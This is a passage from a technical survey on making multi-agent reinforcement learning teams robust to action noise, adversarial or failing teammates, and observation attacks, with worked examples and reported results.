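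Unlike PPO's entropy bonus, the maximum-entropy objective also penalizes entering situations that require precision. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers entropy by 2.3 nats per action dimension. If a robot with eight joints must be that precise for 20 steps, it loses 74 units of entropy reward at β = 0.2, so it will avoid the manoeuvre unless the task reward is large enough to compensate.

High-entropy policies also make values harder to learn in a team, for the same reason as strong exploration noise. If six agents each take their most likely action half the time, they all do so together in only 1.6% of steps, so the critic has little data on the joint action the team will take when its policies are made greedy.

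### Constant, annealed and target-entropy schedules

The policy's final randomness depends on whether β stays constant or changes during training. Annealing reduces β over time, which allows broad exploration early and a precise policy at the end. A target-entropy schedule uses HASAC's automatic temperature, usually with a target of −1 nat per action dimension.

For a Gaussian policy near a peak, using σ² = β/|Q″|, the schedules leave these standard deviations:

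| Schedule | Curvature 0.01 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| β annealed from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Target of −1 nat, three separate tasks | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Target of −1 nat, one task with all three equally common | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The annealed values apply only if the policy has had time to adjust to the falling β. If β reaches zero, the standard deviation keeps shrinking as long as training continues.

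With an entropy target, unlike with a constant β, the result does not depend on the reward scale, because automatic tuning raises β in proportion to the rewards. But the target controls only the average entropy, so the policy in the last row is still almost deterministic at the sharpest peak, where action noise does the most damage.

Even HASAC does not always use a target. Liu and colleagues fixed β at 0.2 for two kinds of walking robot, at 0.0001 for one football task and at 0.00005 for a task where two hands throw and catch objects. At a peak with a curvature of 1, these values would leave standard deviations of 0.45, 0.01 and 0.007. A team trained with a maximum-entropy method can therefore still become nearly deterministic.

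Annealing and greedification both remove the randomness at the end, but they can produce different teams. In the three-action game, greedifying a policy trained just above the threshold gives two agents that always choose action 3. If β instead falls gradually below 1.10, the balance between the first two actions becomes unstable, and a small difference between them is enough to push the team into one of the conventions that earn 2. The annealed team does better under 10% random replacement, but only the greedified team can work with a partner it did not train with.

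## Training against action noise and adversarial teammates

A simulator can add noise to a team's actions during training. Unlike the randomness in a MAPPO policy, this noise does not fade as the agents learn, so they can still practise coping with errors after their policies have become deterministic.

### Noise in the simulator

The simplest way to train against action noise is to have the simulator sometimes replace an agent's chosen action with a random one. MAPPO and HAPPO need no other change if they record the chosen action, rather than the executed one, with the rewards that followed. Their advantages then measure how well each choice turned out under noise. When the training noise matches the test noise, both algorithms directly optimize what Li and colleagues call robustness.

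This can change the plan that a team prefers. Suppose two robots carry a crate that is worth 10 on delivery, and each step costs 0.25. A narrow bridge takes five steps, but if either robot makes a wrong move, the crate falls into the water and the episode ends. A wide road takes ten steps, and there a wrong move only means repeating the step. Noise disturbs each robot with probability ε, and every disturbed move is wrong. A step then succeeds with probability p = (1−ε)², and the expected returns are

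bridge: 10p⁵ − 0.25(1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴)

road: 10 − 2.5/p.

| ε | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.75 | 7.50 |
| 1% | 7.84 | 7.45 |
| 2% | 7.02 | 7.40 |
| 10% | 2.63 | 6.91 |

The road becomes the better plan at an ε of about 1.5%. If six robots had to carry the crate, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%. A team that trains at an ε of 10% and explores both routes should learn to take the road, and its policies can become fully deterministic without losing this protection. When nothing goes wrong, the team earns 7.50 by taking the road instead of 8.75.

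In off-policy methods, the values the critic learns depend on whether the replay buffer stores the chosen action or the executed one. If MADDPG trains with one-step targets and stores the chosen action, the critic learns the value of a choice given that noise may alter it and every later choice. If it stores the executed action instead, the critic's values assume that the actors never make a wrong move on the bridge, and the team prefers the bridge again. MADDPG stores exploration noise this way, recording each action after the noise is added.

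### An adversary that takes over or pushes

Random noise rarely finds the most damaging action, so Tessler and colleagues trained an adversary to choose the disturbance. Both of their formulations look for

max over π, min over π̂ of E[Σₜ γᵗr(sₜ, aₜ)],

where π is the agent's policy and π̂ is the adversary's. As before, the adversary either takes over with probability ε or shifts every action to (1−ε)b + εb̂, where b is the agent's action and b̂ is the adversary's.

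For takeovers, the best achievable value V satisfies

V(s) = (1−ε) maxₐ[r(s, a) + γE V(s′)] + ε min_b[r(s, b) + γE V(s′)].

The agent's choice appears only in the first term, so the agent can always take the single action that maximizes that term. It cannot influence what happens in a step the adversary controls. It prepares for takeovers by avoiding states where one would do more harm, because those states have a lower V.

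The terms do not separate this neatly when noise affects each team member independently. If noise replaces only a partner's action, the agent's own action still takes effect, but in combination with the replacement. This is why the cautious action in the earlier convention game can be worth choosing even though that game lasts only one step.

Randomness can help an agent when an adversary shifts its actions. In the example that Tessler and colleagues use for their proof, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 and earns the square of the executed number. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary pushes towards −1 and the agent earns (1−2ε)², or 0.64 at ε = 0.1. If the agent picks 1 or −1 by a coin flip, the adversary can't predict which way to push, and the agent earns at least (1−ε)² on average, or 0.81. Always picking the same action is a weakness in this example, but the tests by Li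 and colleagues replaced actions instead of shifting them.

To train neural networks on these objectives, Tessler and colleagues modified DDPG, the single-agent ancestor of MADDPG:

1. The actor and the adversary each propose an action. The algorithm executes one of them or the blend, with exploration noise on top, and stores the executed action.
2. The critic's target includes the adversary. For takeovers it is y = r + γ[(1−ε)Q′(s′, μ(s′)) + εQ′(s′, μ̂(s′))], where μ and μ̂ are the actor and the adversary. For shifts, the target evaluates the blended action.
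3. The actor moves towards actions that the critic rates higher, and the adversary moves towards actions that it rates lower.
4. The actor gets several updates for each update of the adversary. The final settings were ten to one for takeovers and one to one for shifts.

Tessler and colleagues tuned these settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with five seeds per configuration. They then tested the policies on several robots with altered masses and with some actions replaced at random. In most tasks, both versions earned higher returns than ordinary DDPG, even without disturbances. They discuss one exception, a pole-balancing task where the takeover version did worse than DDPG, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

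Two of their experiments help show whether exploration noise protects a policy. In the first, they kept the adversary in the critic's target but collected the data without it. The shift version kept most of its advantage, but the takeover version did not work as well unless the adversary also acted during data collection. Accounting for replacement noise in the critic's target was therefore not enough. In the second, on Hopper, they removed exploration noise from the takeover version, and it still beat a DDPG baseline that had explored with noise in its network parameters. This suggests that an agent can become robust without exploration noise if something else disturbs its actions, although the comparison used altered masses and involved no teammates.

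### Flat optima

Lee and Yoon's SAM+PPO protects a policy without disturbing actions during training. At each update, it computes the gradient and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the return fastest. It then computes a second gradient at that point and applies it to the original parameters, which steers training towards the flat optima described earlier.

Lee and Yoon also compared SAM+PPO with RARL, which trains against a learned adversary. Under the same action noise as in the PPO comparison, RARL lost 32% of its return on HalfCheetah, 42% on Hopper and 81% on Walker2d. SAM+PPO lost less on all three robots and also had higher returns than RARL without noise. It was also more robust than ordinary PPO to changes in the robot's body. When the torso was 20% heavier, PPO's return on Walker2d fell from 4,957 to 782, while SAM+PPO's did not fall.

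The method takes more computing time because every update needs a second gradient. Lee and Yoon put the average increase at 61% per iteration, but the times they list give increases of 23%, 77% and 20% on the three robots. The distance the parameters move also needs tuning. On Hopper, a distance of 0.01 worked best, smaller distances gave little protection, and 0.05 made training unstable.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates their theoretical result with more explicit assumptions, including that any small shift in the action can be produced by some small change in the parameters. If the return tolerates every small parameter change, it must then also tolerate the action shifts those changes produce, so a minimum tolerance to action shifts can be guaranteed in a single situation. The result does not cover noise that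 varies independently from step to step. It also assumes that the policy's randomness is fixed, whereas MAPPO's usually shrinks.

Lee and Yoon did not test SAM+PPO on teams. If all the agents share one network, a parameter change shifts all their actions together, much as the gust of wind does in the box-pushing example. SAM+PPO might therefore protect such a team better against a shared disturbance than against independent ones.

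### Worst-case teammates

M3DDPG, a 2019 variant of MADDPG, applies the adversarial idea to the other agents. Each agent looks for the action that maximizes

min over small shifts δ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ + δ),

where a₋ᵢ is the list of the other agents' actions. Solving this exactly would be slow, so M3DDPG shifts those actions by one gradient step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. At a smooth peak of a shared return the slope is zero, though, and the loss from noise comes from curvature. A single gradient step measures the slope, so it can miss the harm at the sharp peaks where action noise does the most damage.

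Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, tested a version of M3DDPG that shifts every agent's action at once. Three agents chased one prey, and an attacker changed the actions of one, two or three of them by up to 0.05 in the direction that the critic rated worst:

| Agents attacked | MADDPG's reward | M3DDPG's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 134.6 | 136.3 |
| One | 130.1 | 132.9 |
| Two | 128.9 | 133.1 |
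| Three | 129.7 | 129.5 |

M3DDPG's reward was a little higher than MADDPG's in most rows, but it was also higher without an attack. The standard deviation of reward between episodes was about 70, so even an average over all 2,500 episodes has a standard error of about 1.4, and most of the differences could be due to chance. When the attacker also changed the agents' observations, attacking all three agents reduced M3DDPG's reward by 6.6% and MADDPG's by 5.4%.

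These results also cannot show how much the protection reduces cooperative return, because Guo, Liu and Zhou kept only defended teams that did about as well as the undefended ones or better. The disturbances were also much smaller than the random replacements Li and colleagues used.

Teams face a further problem if each agent prepares for its own worst case, which may not be the team's. Suppose two robots might work on a wet floor or in a crowd. On the wet floor, robot 1 earns 3 for the team by the fast route or 2 by the slow one, and robot 2 earns nothing. In the crowd, robot 1 earns 0 by the fast route or 1 by the slow one, and robot 2 earns 10. Robot 1's own worst case is the crowd, so it takes the slow route. But the team's worst case is the wet floor, since robot 2 earns so much in the crowd, and on the wet floor the slow route earns the team 2 instead of 3.

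Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, proved that such mismatches disappear if all the agents prepare for the same case, the one that is worst for the team. They built this into QMIX and two related methods, which performed better under changed conditions in heating and ventilation control and in StarCraft.

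Action noise fits one of their models of uncertainty awkwardly. In that model, the environment behaves normally with probability 1−ρ and otherwise moves the team to the worst possible state. If that state is worth zero, the training target becomes

y = r + γ(1−ρ) max Q(next state).

The worst state is the same whatever the team does, so the only effect is to discount the future more heavily. For six agents with ε = 0.1, ρ must be 0.47 to cover every step in which at least one agent is disturbed. With γ = 0.99, a reward two steps ahead counts for only 28% of its value. The team would have little reason to work towards a distant goal or to practise recovering from an error.

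### One agent that keeps failing

Training with a little action noise on every agent gives a team almost no practice with a teammate that has broken down. In the largest voltage task, noise at ε = 0.1 disturbs some agent ten times in a row only about once in 1.5 million episodes. The team also needs to respond differently, since it should usually keep its plan after an isolated error but may need a new one after a permanent failure.

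EIR-MAPPO, a 2024 method, trains teams in which an adversary may control one of the agents. The other agents do not know which one, so they form a belief about it from what they have observed, and their policies depend on that belief.

Bayes' rule shows how such a belief can develop. Suppose each teammate has a 2% chance of having failed, and a failed one picks among five actions at random, so 80% of its actions are unexpected. A healthy teammate has a deterministic policy, but 10% replacement noise makes 8% of its actions unexpected. Each unexpected action therefore multiplies the odds of failure by ten. The probability of failure is 17% after one unexpected action, 67% after two in a row, and 95% after three.

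Without that noise, a nearly deterministic teammate might act unexpectedly only 0.1% of the time, and a single unexpected action would raise the probability of a failure to 94%. If the teammate's policy produced unexpected actions 10% of the time, one such action would raise the probability only to 14%. Low entropy therefore makes faults easier to detect, the opposite of its role in Li and colleagues' explanation. An adversary that behaves normally until a critical moment would defeat this kind of detection.

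Agents benefit from suspecting that a partner has failed only if they have something better to do in that case. Suppose a robot can keep helping its partner, which earns 6.9 if the partner works and −2 if it has failed, or do a separate job worth 3. It should switch to the separate job when the probability that its partner has failed exceeds 44%, so under 10% noise it should wait for a second unexpected action. A team that has trained only with small noise has no reason to learn to switch.

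### Strategic risk aversion

A teammate may also be unreliable without being broken or hostile. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train each agent against an imaginary partner that tries to lower its return but pays a penalty for departing from the real partner's policy. Leaving out an entropy bonus, agent i maximizes

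min over p of E[return | πᵢ, p] + (1/τ)KL(p, π₋ᵢ),

where p is the imaginary partner's policy, π₋ᵢ is the real partner's policy, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A larger τ makes departures cheaper and the agent more cautious. The resulting algorithm, SRPO, adds a second network that plays the imaginary partner to IPPO.

For a single decision, the minimum equals

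−(1/τ) ln E[exp(−τ × payoff)],

with the average taken over the real partner's actions. In the convention game, suppose the partner means to play action 1 but plays action 2 by mistake with probability q. An ordinary agent switches from action 1 to the cautious action 3 when q exceeds 25%. With τ = 1, a risk-averse agent switches at 3.2%.

If q is exactly zero, however, the penalty for playing 2 is infinite, so the agent ignores that possibility. If the partner's policy is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the return is linear in its action with slope g, the imaginary partner shifts the action by gτσ². With g = 1 and τ = 10, the shift is 0.1 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.001 when σ is 0.01. Entropy collapse therefore removes protection in this method, because the agent prepares only for errors that its partner's policy makes plausible. An entropy bonus or noise in the simulator could keep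 those errors plausible.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues measured how well agents work with partners they had not trained with. Their version of Overcooked adds private penalties for moving and colliding to the shared reward. In all 30 seeds, one of the IPPO agents learned to stand back and let the other do the work, and two such agents failed when paired. With SRPO, both agents contributed and earned more, and they did about as well with new partners as with familiar ones.

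They also proved that risk aversion can raise the shared reward when agents pay for their own effort. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target. Without risk aversion, each robot supplies a third of the required force, because it saves effort by relying on the other. With moderate risk aversion, each supplies 40% and they get closer to the target. A team with one shared reward and no private costs has no incentive to hold back effort, so it may not get this benefit. In a game of tag where the chasers had only a shared reward, SRPO slightly lowered the return with familiar partners.

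In a simulated warehouse, a single adversary network replaced one randomly chosen robot in each training run. SRPO did not lower the return of the four robots that had trained together, and when the team grew to ten, robots trained with SRPO delivered more than those trained with IPPO. SRPO also helped pairs of language models that debated mathematics problems. In the pair that improved most, both models gave the right answer 84.8% of the time, up from 71.0% with IPPO. None of these tests replaced a trained partner's actions at random, so SRPO's robustness to ordinary action noise remains untested.

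### Smoothness and observation errors

ERNIE, which Li and colleagues included in their study, adds a penalty when a small change in an agent's input causes a large change in its behaviour. In its basic form the penalty is

max over small δ of D(π(·|o), π(·|o + δ)),

where D measures the difference between the two action distributions. This can limit how an error spreads through a team. If a disturbed robot ends up slightly out of place, its teammates see slightly different observations and, with smooth policies, adjust only slightly. The penalty does nothing about the first error, because action noise acts after the policy has made its choice. If it is too strong, agents may stop responding to differences that matter, as happened in Thakur and Singhal's experiments with agent order.

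Preparing for action noise can even make observation errors worse. Take the earlier example in which x moves to x + u and the controller chooses u = −Kx. Independent noise with variance 1 in either the action or the observation leads to these average squared deviations of x:

| K | Noise in the action | Noise in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.82 |

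A stronger controller corrects more of a disturbed action, but it also reacts more strongly to a false reading. It is therefore unsurprising that robustness to one kind of disturbance transfers poorly to the other, as Li and colleagues found.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), four agents sharing one PPO policy had to reach their goals on an 8×8 grid. Their success rate was 95.8% with accurate observations and 2.5% under the strongest attack on their observations. Training on attacked observations, with a smoothness penalty much like ERNIE's, raised success under that attack to 59.2%. Adding a term that rewarded stable choices under noise raised it to 77.5%, while success with accurate observations was still 95.0%. Ahmed did not test disturbed actions.

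Training against an adversary can itself cause entropy collapse. In early runs, Ahmed computed the attacks from the policy that was learning, so the attacks changed whenever the policy did. Within a few iterations, the policy's entropy fell below 0.2 nats, about an eighth of the maximum for five actions. Ahmed then computed the attacks from a frozen copy of an earlier policy, and later raised the entropy bonus slightly so the agents would keep exploring.
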